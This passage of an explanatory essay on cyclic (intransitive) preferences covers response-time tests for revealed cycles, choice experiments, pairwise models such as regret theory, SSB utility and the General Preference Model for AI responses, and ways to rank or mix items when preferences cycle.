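2. If x leads at every deadline, then at every level s, momentary preferences for x stronger than s are at least as common as momentary preferences for y stronger than s.
3. The average strength v(x, y) is the total, over all levels s, of the first frequency minus the second. None of these differences is negative, so the average isn't either.

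Ana's choice between the holiday and the laptop, in the example near the start, shows why the speed of a choice matters. The holiday seemed better by 1 unit on three occasions in four, but the laptop seemed better by 5 units on the fourth, so it was ahead on average. If people choose faster when their preference is stronger, Ana chooses the laptop faster than the holiday. Suppose she takes one second to choose the laptop and three to choose the holiday. The laptop then leads at a two-second deadline, because she makes none of her holiday choices by then. The condition therefore fails, and the method gives no conclusion.

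Now suppose the laptop seems better by only half a unit on the fourth occasion. She then chooses the laptop more slowly than she chooses the holiday, so by any deadline she has more often chosen the holiday, which is also the better option on average. Her laptop choices are slow errors. When noise makes someone choose against their average preference, the momentary preference is usually weak, so the choice takes longer.

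The same reasoning applies to the adviser who switches between transitive orders. Suppose the nearest meeting place is worth 2 units to her, the next 1 and the furthest 0. On Wednesdays and Fridays she picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre because it is worth 1 unit more. On Mondays she picks the alumni centre, which is worth 2 units more, and she chooses faster. The alumni centre therefore leads at early deadlines, so the method doesn't lead to the conclusion that she prefers the coffee shop.

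More generally, if every momentary preference comes from a utility function, the average utility difference between two options is the difference between their average utilities, and average utilities can't form a cycle. So if x leads y, y leads z and z leads x, each at every deadline, no mixture of utility functions can explain the choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this a revealed transitivity violation. Birnbaum's person with 5%, 5% and 25% errors can't produce one either, because in the long run the method never reveals a preference for the option chosen less often.

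### Two experiments with response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had 60 people choose one lottery from each of 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions. Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people in a brain scanner choose 20 times from each of ten pairs of gambles much like Tversky's. The figures are averages across participants.

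| Measure | Davis-Stober | Kalenscher |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Share of those violations with only fast choices | 54.38% | 90.25% |
| Possible cycles in which the method revealed every preference | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those cycles that were revealed violations | 19.24% | 13.83% |

The second row gives a rough check that doesn't use the theorem. A pair is counted as fast if the person's average time on it was below their median time over all choices. If noise caused the violations, most should include at least one slow, difficult choice, but many had none.

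The last row gives the main result, which covers only cycles where the method identified the person's preference for every pair. The method confirmed about a fifth of all violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the Davis-Stober data and two fifths in the Kalenscher data. The rest could be noise or real cycles. People also differed widely, with revealed cycles ranging from 2% to 40% in one experiment and from 0% to 50% in the other.

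The most frequent cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one Tversky's gambles should produce. People repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they had started with.

This evidence of intransitive preferences is not conclusive, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call it that. The theorem applies to true choice probabilities and response-time distributions, but the data give only estimates of them. The procedure checks whether one estimated curve stays above another, without testing whether the gap could be due to chance. In their example of a revealed violation, participant 27 in the Kalenscher experiment chose the first of three options over the second 65% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the third over the first 60% of the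 time. The 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference between two options has about a 25% chance of choosing a given one at least 12 times.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter's earlier reanalysis, a 2015 commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' paper *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, did allow for sampling error in the choices but ignored response times. If both papers number the participants the same way, Brown and colleagues found that a mixture of transitive orders describes participant 27's choices best. Kalenscher and colleagues had classified 18 of their 30 participants as intransitive. Brown and colleagues found that seven fitted models that allow cycles and 14 fitted transitive models, while the other nine participants' choices didn't settle the question.

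### If speed doesn't track strength of preference

The method also assumes that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Plenty of evidence shows that people tend to decide faster when the options are further apart in value, but the theorem needs the link between speed and strength to hold for every momentary preference within a pair.

If response times were unrelated to strength of preference, choices of x and y would be equally fast, F would be the same on both sides, and the condition would reduce to p(x) ≥ p(y), the majority rule that Tversky used. The adviser would then count as having a preference cycle, even though each of her three orders is transitive.

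The results can't easily rule out the possibility that response times were uninformative. In that case, the method would confirm a more or less arbitrary subset of the majority preferences, and violations of transitivity could be about as common in that subset as in the full data. The rates were in fact similar, at 19% in the subset and about 21% overall in one experiment, and 14% and 15% in the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that real cycles may be equally common where the method reaches no conclusion. This is also possible, but the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

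It would be worse if, for one option, stronger preferences led to slower choices. Perhaps Ana prefers the laptop by 5 units only when she stops to think about work, which takes time. Her strongest preferences would then produce her slowest choices. By every deadline she would have chosen the holiday more often than the laptop, and the method would wrongly conclude that she prefers the holiday. Something similar could happen if people apply a quick rule, such as taking the larger prize, and only sometimes go on to weigh the chances.

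Simple distraction is less of a threat. It makes choices slower and less related to preferences, so the condition should usually fail, and the method then gives no conclusion instead of a wrong one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found no significant difference in revealed violations between the first and second halves of sessions, or between sessions with and without a time limit.

### A minority, and partly a matter of presentation

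More recent work also points to cycles in a minority of people. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares models of how people choose between gambles. For about 20% of participants, the best-fitting model is one that allows cycles, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, prize with prize and chance with chance. That share is close to the seven in 30 (23%) whom Brown and colleagues identified. It is somewhat lower than Birnbaum's seven in 22 (32%), but his gambles were designed to produce cycles.

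*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity even under the test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Across three experiments, people's choices were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to combine each option's features into an overall judgement. Whether someone's choices form a cycle therefore depends partly on how researchers display the options.

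Most of this evidence comes from gambles for money. There is much less for medical outcomes, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the evidence for cycles between hypothetical treatments as less robust. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 98 economics students chose between treatments that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the number of days with migraine. Each student made only six choices, three in each of two sets. With so few choices, a researcher can look for patterns across the group but can't tell whether an individual's circular choices are a mistake or a preference.

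## What can replace a utility function when preferences cycle?

The usual replacement for a utility function is the strength-of-preference function v(x, y) from the response-time method. This function assigns a number to each pair of options, and swapping the options reverses only the sign, so v(x, y) = −v(y, x).

In 1974, the economist Wayne Shafer developed the idea of replacing the utility function with a function v that compares two options at a time. For a finite list of options, v always exists if the person has a view on every pair. It can equal 1 when she prefers the first option, −1 when she prefers the second and 0 when she is indifferent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that Shafer proved a continuous v exists for options that vary continuously, such as bundles of goods, if the preferences are continuous and strictly convex (roughly, people like mixtures better than extremes).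 The preferences don't have to be transitive.

A utility function is the special case

v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y)

In this case, the strengths around any loop cancel out:

v(A, B) + v(B, C) + v(C, A) = 0

If a utility function exists, the strengths of preference around a loop of three options sum to zero, so they can't all be positive and the preferences can't cycle. Under the logistic rule, the strength v is the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y. In Ana's first table, the strengths are 1.10 for holiday over laptop, 1.10 for laptop over concert and −2.20 for concert over holiday, which sum to zero. In her second table, all three strengths are positive, so her preferences cycle. Each is about 0.85, and they sum to 2.54.

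A nonzero sum around a loop doesn't always mean that preferences cycle. If someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 55%, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.61, but the order is still transitive. Only the sign of each strength determines which of two options the person prefers, though the sizes matter once the options include lotteries or the choices include noise.

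By itself, v just restates the person's preferences pair by pair. To predict anything new, a theory needs a formula for v.

### Comparing options feature by feature

Amos Tversky proposed one such formula, the additive-difference model, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the paper that introduced his five gambles. The person compares the two options on each feature, and then adds up the results:

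v(x, y) = F₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + F₂(u₂(x₂) − u₂(y₂)) + …

Here x₁ is the first feature of option x, u₁ is the value of that feature, and F₁ determines how much a difference of a given size in that value counts. Each F is increasing, and reversing a difference reverses the sign of F. If every F multiplies the difference by a constant, v is a difference between two utilities and preferences cannot cycle. Cycles can arise when some F gives large differences more or less than proportional weight.

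In Tversky's gambles, neighbouring gambles differ by $1.40 in the prize and by 1/24 in the chance of winning. Suppose a person values a difference in prize at its dollar amount, but values a difference of k/24 in the chance of winning at k²/2 dollars.

| Comparison | Prize advantage of a | Chance advantage of the other gamble | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with b | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| a with c | 2.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
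| a with d | 4.20 | 4.50 | −0.30 |
| a with e | 5.60 | 8.00 | −2.40 |

The other neighbouring pairs differ by the same amounts as a and b, so this person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a. If she counted each twenty-fourth as 1, she would prefer a to each of the other four, and there would be no cycle.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) describe a cruder rule, which ignores differences in probability below a threshold such as 0.1. Tversky's formula technically excludes this rule, because an increasing F never ignores a difference completely. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) explain in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement* that letting F be flat in places permits such thresholds. Bouyssou called this version the weak additive-difference model.

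Looser models don't need a value for each level of a feature, only a number for each pair of levels. The loosest can fit any preferences over a finite list of options, so no set of choices could count against it. Tversky's version, by contrast, makes testable predictions. For example, it predicts that when two options differ in only one feature, the levels they share on the other features don't affect which option is preferred. It also predicts that preferences among the levels of a single feature are transitive.

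### Regret and salience

Regret theory, which David Bell and the team of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, compares lotteries event by event. The person considers what she would get from each lottery if an event happened, and how she would feel about having chosen the other one. In the notation of Baillon and colleagues,

v(X, Y) = p₁ × Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + p₂ × Q(u(x₂) − u(y₂)) + …

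where p₁ is the probability of the first event, and x₁ and y₁ are what the two lotteries pay if it happens. If Q is a straight line, this is the difference in expected utility. If Q is convex for positive differences, one large regret outweighs several small ones that add up to the same amount.

The options that Baillon and colleagues built for their students show how this leads to a cycle. Each beats the next by two steps of utility in one of three equally likely events and loses by one step in the other two, so if Q squares the size of a difference and keeps its sign,

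v(A, B) = (4 − 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.67

The values of v(B, C) and v(C, A) are also 0.67, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If Q takes the square root instead, each value is −0.20 and the cycle reverses.

Salience theory, by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, explains cycles by attention. Payoffs that contrast strongly stand out, so people give them too much weight. One way to write it is

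v(X, Y) = p₁ × s(x₁, y₁) × (u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + p₂ × s(x₂, y₂) × (u(x₂) − u(y₂)) + …

where s measures how much the contrast stands out. Cycles can arise because the weight on a payoff depends on what it is up against, so the same lottery has a different value in each comparison. If s is simply the size of the utility difference, this formula gives the squared regret function from the example. In the usual versions, s also depends on the amounts, so $1 against $11 stands out more than $101 against $111.

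Under either formula, preferences among sure things are transitive, because v has the same sign as u(x) − u(y) when both options are certain. These theories could explain why Ana's choices between gambles form a cycle, but not why her choices between a holiday, a laptop and a concert ticket do.

Regret theory also uses probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't account for people ignoring small differences in probability. Baillon and colleagues describe a model by Loomes that accounts for both. It compares two ratios, one for the probabilities favouring each option and one for the sizes of the advantages. In their example, the probability favouring A is half the probability favouring B, but A's advantage is twice as large. The two ratios offset each other unless the person gives extra weight to the larger advantage, which Loomes represents by raising the second ratio to a power above 1. With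 that extra weight, she prefers A to B, and the same cycle follows.

### Extending v from outcomes to lotteries

The mathematician Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a form that Germain Kreweras had proposed in 1961, starts with a strength of preference φ(x, y) for each pair of outcomes. To compare two lotteries, it averages φ over every pair of outcomes they could produce:

v(P, Q) = the sum of P(x) × Q(y) × φ(x, y) over all pairs x, y

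Here P(x) is the chance of outcome x under lottery P. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), this expression is again the difference in expected utility. Otherwise preferences between outcomes can cycle, and preferences between lotteries can cycle even when those between outcomes don't.

Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to beat the other has cyclic preferences among Birnbaum's gambles X (£15, £15 or £3), Y (a sure £10) and Z (£27, £5 or £5). For her, φ(x, y) is 1 if x is more than y and −1 if it is less. Her preferences among amounts of money are transitive, but v is 0.33 for X over Y, 0.33 for Y over Z and 0.11 for Z over X. If φ(x, y) were x − y instead, she would rank the gambles by average payoff, with Z (£12.33) first, then X (£11) and Y (£10), and there would be no cycle.

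SSB utility suits qualitative outcomes because φ needs no amounts. Lotteries can even measure it. Suppose Ana prefers the holiday to the laptop and the laptop to the concert, and is indifferent between the laptop and a lottery that gives the holiday with probability p and the concert otherwise. Then

p × φ(holiday, laptop) = (1 − p) × φ(laptop, concert)

With p = 3/4, her preference for the laptop over the concert is three times as strong as her preference for the holiday over the laptop. Expected utility gives the same ratio, but it also requires the strength of her preference for the holiday over the concert to be the sum of the other two. Under SSB utility, this third strength is a separate number, and it can be negative. The researcher needs another lottery question to find it. If she prefers the concert to the holiday, for example, the researcher can look for a mixture of concert and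 laptop that she finds exactly as good as the holiday.

### What happens if transitivity is restored

If preferences follow SSB utility and are also transitive, they must follow weighted expected utility, as Fishburn proved in 1983. Gilbert, Benabbou and colleagues (2017), in *Incremental Decision Making Under Risk with the Weighted Expected Utility Model*, describe this theory, which Chew Soo Hong developed. Each outcome has two numbers, u and w, and a lottery's u and w are the averages over its outcomes. The strength of preference is

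v(P, Q) = u(P) × w(Q) − u(Q) × w(P)

When w is positive, P is preferred to Q exactly when u(P)/w(P) is larger than u(Q)/w(Q). Every lottery again has a single value, so cycles are impossible. If w is the same for every outcome, the theory reduces to expected utility.

The second number lets the theory explain choices like those in Allais's problem. Gilbert and colleagues use a version in which most people choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They express each amount as a share x of $4,000 and set u = x² and w = 1 − √x.

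| Lottery | u | w | u/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 0.563 | 0.134 | 4.20 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4.00 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.141 | 0.784 | 0.18 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.25 |

The ratios match both choices, which no expected utility function can do. Accounting for violations of independence therefore doesn't require giving up transitivity.

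Measuring two numbers for every outcome takes more questions than measuring one, and Gilbert and colleagues consider a full measurement prohibitive. Their method instead chooses each question so that either answer halves the remaining uncertainty about u or w for one promising lottery. It stops once it finds a lottery close enough to the best. This helps a person make a decision but doesn't give a researcher a complete set of values.

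### Blades and chests

The theories so far begin with an explanation for cycles. A second group of models comes from statistics and machine learning, where the aim is to predict the results of many comparisons without assuming a cause. In the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016, each item has two positions in a space of d dimensions, a "blade" and a "chest". An item has an advantage when its blade is close to the other item's chest. One version, as *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) sets it out, is

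v(i, j) = |blade(j) − chest(i)|² − |blade(i) − chest(j)|² + γ(i) − γ(j)

where the bars mean distance. The γ terms are ordinary scores, so with all blades and chests at the same point the model becomes Bradley-Terry. A second version multiplies the positions instead of measuring distances.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains the model with rock-paper-scissors. The three chests are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and each item's blade is at the chest of the item it beats. Rock's blade is therefore at distance 0 from scissors' chest, while scissors' blade is at distance 1 from rock's chest. If the γ scores are equal, v(rock, scissors) = 1, and rock beats scissors 73% of the time under the logistic rule. A larger triangle raises this probability.

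The positions are hard to estimate because finding the best fit is a non-convex problem. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* adds that the model performs well when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of items. The number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of items, as it would if every pair had its own value.

### Predicting choices from more than two options

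Pairwise strengths don't determine what someone chooses when all the options are available at once. Ragain and Ugander (2016), in *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains*, connect the two. Imagine a marker that moves between the available options, jumping from i to j at a rate q(i, j). In the long run it spends a certain share of its time on each option, and the model uses that share as the chance of choosing it. With only two options,

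P(i over j) = q(j, i) / (q(i, j) + q(j, i))

These pairwise chances can form a cycle. Suppose Ana chooses the holiday over the laptop 90% of the time, the laptop over the concert 70% and the concert over the holiday 70%. If the rates equal these percentages, the model predicts that she chooses the holiday 40% of the time, the concert 36% and the laptop 24% when all three are on offer.

When all three percentages are 70%, as in her second table, she takes each option a third of the time. But when she chooses between just the laptop and the holiday, she takes the laptop only 30% of the time. Adding the concert ticket therefore makes her more likely to take the laptop, which can't happen if her choices come from a mixture of transitive orders.

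Ragain and Ugander tested the model on surveys of travel around San Francisco, which covered 5,029 commuting trips with six options, such as driving alone or cycling, and 3,157 shopping trips with eight. On held-out trips, its prediction error was 36% lower for commuting and 47% lower for shopping than that of the standard model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets. Its error was also 24% and 32% lower than that of a mixture of such models. The fitted rates imply two cycles of three among the commuting options, out of a possible eight, and six among the shopping options, out of a possible 20. This is weak evidence that any individual traveller has cyclic preferences, because the surveys combine many people, whose different transitive orders can produce a cycle when combined, and because the researchers inferred the pairwise preferences from choices among larger sets.

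### Items on a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed the General Preference Model for comparing the responses of AI systems. A neural network reads each response and gives it an embedding, which is a list of coordinates. In the simplest case there are two coordinates, a and b, and

v(i, j) = b(i) × a(j) − a(i) × b(j)

If a is 1 for every item, this is b(i) − b(j), and the model is Bradley-Terry. The items then lie on a straight line. If instead they all lie at distance 1 from the centre, each at its own angle, the formula becomes

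v(i, j) = sin(angle of i − angle of j)

Now put the concert at 0 degrees, the laptop at 120 and the holiday at 240.

| Comparison | Difference in angle | v | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with concert | 120° | 0.866 | 70% |
| Holiday with laptop | 120° | 0.866 | 70% |
| Concert with holiday | −240° | 0.866 | 70% |

A difference of −240 degrees is the same as 120 degrees, so the concert beats the holiday, which completes the cycle. These frequencies almost exactly match those in Ana's second table, where the best Bradley-Terry fit predicted 50% for every pair. If all the items lie within less than half the circle, their order is transitive.

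One circle can't represent every pattern. Suppose Ana likes a fourth option, a bicycle, better than all three. The sine of the difference between its angle and each of the others (0, 120 and 240 degrees) would have to be positive, but those three sines always sum to zero. A second pair of coordinates solves this, for example by giving the bicycle a high ordinary score. The model can add up results from several pairs of coordinates, and for responses from an AI system it weights each pair according to the user's request. The weights can also represent stronger preferences. With a weight of 5 on the circle above, each winner is chosen 99% of the time.

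Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any table of strengths if it has enough coordinates, at most twice as many as there are items. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model to train AI systems, traces the formula back to SSB utility. Both formulas multiply two lists of numbers, one for each option, and the result changes sign when the options are swapped. In SSB utility, the lists contain the probabilities of known outcomes, whereas the embedding's coordinates are learned and may have no clear meaning.

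To test the model, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic comparisons from AI responses rated for honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities. The model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63% of them. Any fixed ranking gets at least one comparison wrong in each cycle of three, so Bradley-Terry could have reached at most 67%. Since the researchers constructed the cycles, the test shows that the model can learn them, not how often they occur in people's judgements.

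### The cost of giving up one number per item

The models differ greatly in how many numbers a researcher has to estimate.

| Model | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 99 |
| One circle (an angle per item and one overall weight) | 10 | 100 |
| Blade-chest in two dimensions, without γ scores | 40 | 400 |
| A separate strength for every pair | 45 | 4,950 |
| Pairwise choice Markov chain | 90 | 9,900 |

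The circle needs only one more number than Bradley-Terry, so representing a cycle isn't necessarily expensive. Representing every possible pattern is.

If every pair has its own strength, the answers about one pair can't be used to estimate any other. At 20 choices per pair, Ana would have to make 900 choices for ten items and 99,000 for a hundred. Assuming a transitive order doesn't solve this unless the assumption also limits the choice frequencies. Shah and colleagues note that weak or moderate stochastic transitivity does not guarantee accurate estimates of the choice probabilities, however many items there are.

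Embeddings can predict choices between items that nobody has compared, but the same data may fit several predictions where Bradley-Terry gives one. Suppose Ana takes the holiday over the laptop 70% of the time and the laptop over the concert 70% of the time, and has never compared the holiday with the concert. Bradley-Terry predicts that she will take the holiday over the concert 84% of the time. On a circle with a weight of 1, a frequency of 70% fits an angle of either 60 or 120 degrees between two items. The prediction for the holiday over the concert is 70% if both angles are 60 degrees, 30% if both are 120, and 50% if there is one of each. Only a direct comparison, or comparisons with other items, can show which prediction is right.

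Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, tested whether the extra flexibility is worth it. Their method estimates the whole table of strengths, favouring tables that a few coordinates per item can nearly reproduce. Unlike with blade-chest, the problem is convex. They prove that the average squared error in the choice probabilities shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of opponents each item meets, and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor for tables of this kind. If every pair is compared, quadrupling the number of items halves the error, whereas under strong stochastic transitivity the error would fall to about a quarter.

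They compared their method with Bradley-Terry on the results of two competitive games, holding back 30% of the matches.

| Matches | Players | Pairs that had met | Lee and Chen, correct predictions | Bradley-Terry, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II (a strategy video game) | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

In StarCraft II, players choose between units that are strong against some opponents and weak against others, so cycles are plausible. The fitted model violates transitivity in 70% of groups of three players, but Lee and Chen use the strong form of transitivity, so many of these groups may not contain a cycle. In tennis, the flexible model did slightly worse, probably because it had more to estimate and there were few cycles to find. Evidence on human preferences points to cycles in a minority of people,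 so the flexible model could likewise offer little gain for most people.

We also lose the ability to report a single value for each item. On the circle, the laptop has a strength of 0.87 against the concert and −0.87 against the holiday. Its angle of 120 degrees can't serve as its value, because no angle is better or worse than any other, and rotating the whole circle would change the angle without changing any predictions.

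## What is an item worth if preferences go in a circle?

A table of preference strengths for every pair describes a cycle accurately, but it doesn't settle which item to give someone. Researchers have several methods for turning a cyclic table into scores, a ranking or a mixture, and these methods can give different best items for the same table.

Suppose Ana prefers the holiday to the laptop with a strength of 3, the laptop to the concert with a strength of 1, and the concert to the holiday with a strength of 1. If these strengths are log-odds, she takes the holiday over the laptop 95% of the time and follows each of the other two preferences 73% of the time.

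| Method | Result | Preferences it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares scores | Holiday 2/3, concert 0, laptop −2/3 | Two of three |
| Minimum reversal | Holiday, laptop, concert, tied with concert, holiday, laptop | One of three |
| Maximal lottery | Concert 3/5, holiday 1/5, laptop 1/5 | None, but it gives no ranking |

### Scores, with the cycle left over

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, look for the scores whose differences come closest to the strengths. For Ana, they would minimise

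(s(holiday) − s(laptop) − 3)² + (s(laptop) − s(concert) − 1)² + (s(concert) − s(holiday) − 1)²

If the data cover every pair equally, each item's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of items. The holiday gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, the concert (1 − 1)/3 = 0 and the laptop (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3. Each strength is then the difference between the two items' scores plus a remainder that the scores don't explain.

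| Comparison | Strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday over laptop | 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Laptop over concert | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Concert over holiday | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The leftover part is a pure cycle. Each item gains 5/3 against one rival and loses 5/3 against the other, so the cycle favours none of them. Mathematicians call this split the Hodge decomposition. It always exists and is unique.

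The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original strengths, 2.67 + 8.33 = 11. The cycle accounts for 8.33, or 76% of the total, so the scores describe Ana's preferences badly. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting this share along with any ranking. They don't treat the cycle as noise by default, and when it is large, they see no reason to consider the scores more informative than the cycle.

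They tried the method on six films from Netflix's ratings data. The cyclic share was 30% when they compared films by how many viewers rated one above the other, and 77% when they used the average difference in stars. They also report 115% for a third measure, but a least-squares remainder shouldn't exceed 100%, so these figures need some caution. The clearest inconsistency involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose scores were almost equal, and they advise against trusting the order of those two. The data combine many viewers, so the cycles don't show that any one viewer had cyclic preferences.

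The decomposition can also show where a ranking is reliable. In an example from the same paper, food lovers as a group may have circular preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The scores then separate the two groups correctly, but the order within each group means little. If some pairs are missing from the data, preferences can also form longer loops that don't show up in any set of three items.

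These scores generalise a voting rule that the Chevalier de Borda proposed in the 18th century. With n candidates, a voter's first choice gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and so on down to zero. A candidate's points from one voter equal the number of rivals the voter ranks lower, so the Borda score counts pairwise wins. When every voter ranks every candidate, least squares on wins and losses gives the same order as the Borda score.

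The Bradley-Terry model also ranks items by total wins if each pair comes up equally often. Fitted to Ana's choice frequencies, it gives the order holiday, concert, laptop, with scores of about 0.30, 0 and −0.30 on the log scale. These scores imply that she chooses the holiday over the laptop 65% of the time, and the least-squares scores imply 79%, but she actually chooses it 95% of the time. Two methods can therefore give the same order but differ by a factor of two in how much more one item is worth than another.

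Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that preferences cycle only when the cyclic part dominates the part that the scores explain. Even when preferences don't cycle, least-squares scores can rank the items in a different order. Suppose Ana prefers the holiday to both other items with a strength of 1, and the laptop to the concert with a strength of 5. Her preferences are transitive and rank the holiday first, then the laptop, then the concert. The least-squares scores are 4/3 for the laptop, 2/3 for the holiday and −2 for the concert, so the method puts the laptop first.

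The computation needed for least squares grows at most with the cube of the number of items. Separating the leftover part into short and long loops can take far more, up to the ninth power in the worst case. Recent models estimate the scores and the cyclic part together, including those in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) and, for people's preferences between AI responses, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026).

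### Reversing as little as possible

Another approach is to assume that some of Ana's comparisons are wrong and find the ranking for which the overturned preferences have the smallest total strength. With three items, there are six rankings to check.

| Ranking | Preferences reversed | Strength reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday, laptop, concert | Concert over holiday | 1 |
| Concert, holiday, laptop | Laptop over concert | 1 |
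| Holiday, concert, laptop | Concert over holiday, laptop over concert | 2 |
| Laptop, concert, holiday | Holiday over laptop | 3 |
| Laptop, holiday, concert | Holiday over laptop, concert over holiday | 4 |
| Concert, laptop, holiday | Holiday over laptop, laptop over concert | 4 |

The least-squares order comes third. To keep all the errors moderate, it contradicts two of Ana's preferences, whereas minimum reversal puts the whole error on one comparison. Minimum reversal makes more sense if the cycle arose because Ana pressed the wrong button once, and least squares makes more sense if every strength is slightly off.

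Both tied rankings put the holiday above the laptop, but one puts the concert last and the other puts it first. If Ana's preference for the concert over the holiday had a strength of 1.1 instead of 1, the concert would come first, and at 0.9 it would come last. Either change would move the concert's least-squares score by only 0.03. Minimum reversal also gives only an order, not values.

Minimum reversal has the advantage of leaving preferences unchanged when they are already transitive. It always ranks an item first if that item beats every other, which Borda scores don't guarantee. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how much the two rankings can differ. The item that minimum reversal ranks first always has a higher Borda score than the item it ranks last, and minimum reversal always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser. The two rankings can otherwise differ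 in any way.

Voting theorists know minimum reversal as the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why the two are the same problem. On each pair, any ranking disagrees with at least as many voters as there are in the minority, so a ranking adds to this minimum only when it reverses a majority preference.

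Finding the ranking that best fits the choices is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items. A computer can check all 3.6 million rankings of ten items one by one, but 20 items have about 2.4 billion billion. Researchers proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard in general, and in 2006 that it remains NP-hard when every pair has a strict winner.

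OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a proof that three voters are enough to make the problem hard, which settled a 25-year-old question. Peters then simplified the proof and had it checked in the proof language Lean. The result also applies to one person who ranks items on three criteria and prefers whichever item wins on at least two. Approximate methods and exact searches can still work well on particular lists.

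### A mixture that nothing beats

A preference cycle has no best item, but it does have a best mixture. Suppose Ana gets the concert with probability 3/5, the holiday with probability 1/5 and the laptop with probability 1/5. The mixture's average strength against each item is

- against the holiday: 3/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 3 = 0
- against the laptop: 1/5 × 3 − 3/5 × 1 = 0
- against the concert: 1/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 1 = 0

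A maximal lottery is a random mixture of items that no single item beats on average, so no other mixture beats it either. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. The lottery's probabilities are an optimal strategy for a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which two players each pick an item and the one with the preferred item wins points equal to the strength of the preference. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. It is almost always unique, and a computer can find it quickly by linear programming.

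In a cycle of three, each item's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. The concert gets the largest share because Ana's preference for the holiday over the laptop is the strongest of the three, not because she likes the concert most, so the probabilities are not values. If one item beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1, and the lottery doesn't show how the others compare.

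If Ana's preferences between lotteries follow Fishburn's SSB utility, she likes this mixture at least as much as any item or any other mixture. So she has a best choice despite her cycle, provided she may randomise. But if the draw gives her the laptop, she would still rather have the holiday. Brandl and colleagues mention that the probabilities can also be read as shares of time or money, which avoids this problem. For example, Ana could spend 3/5 of her leisure budget on concerts.

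Their main result is that, among rules that vary continuously and rarely give ties, only maximal lotteries meet two conditions. First, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of one option must not change any other option's probability. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves a version of the same result in a different framework. For one person, the two groups of voters could be two batches of that person's answers.

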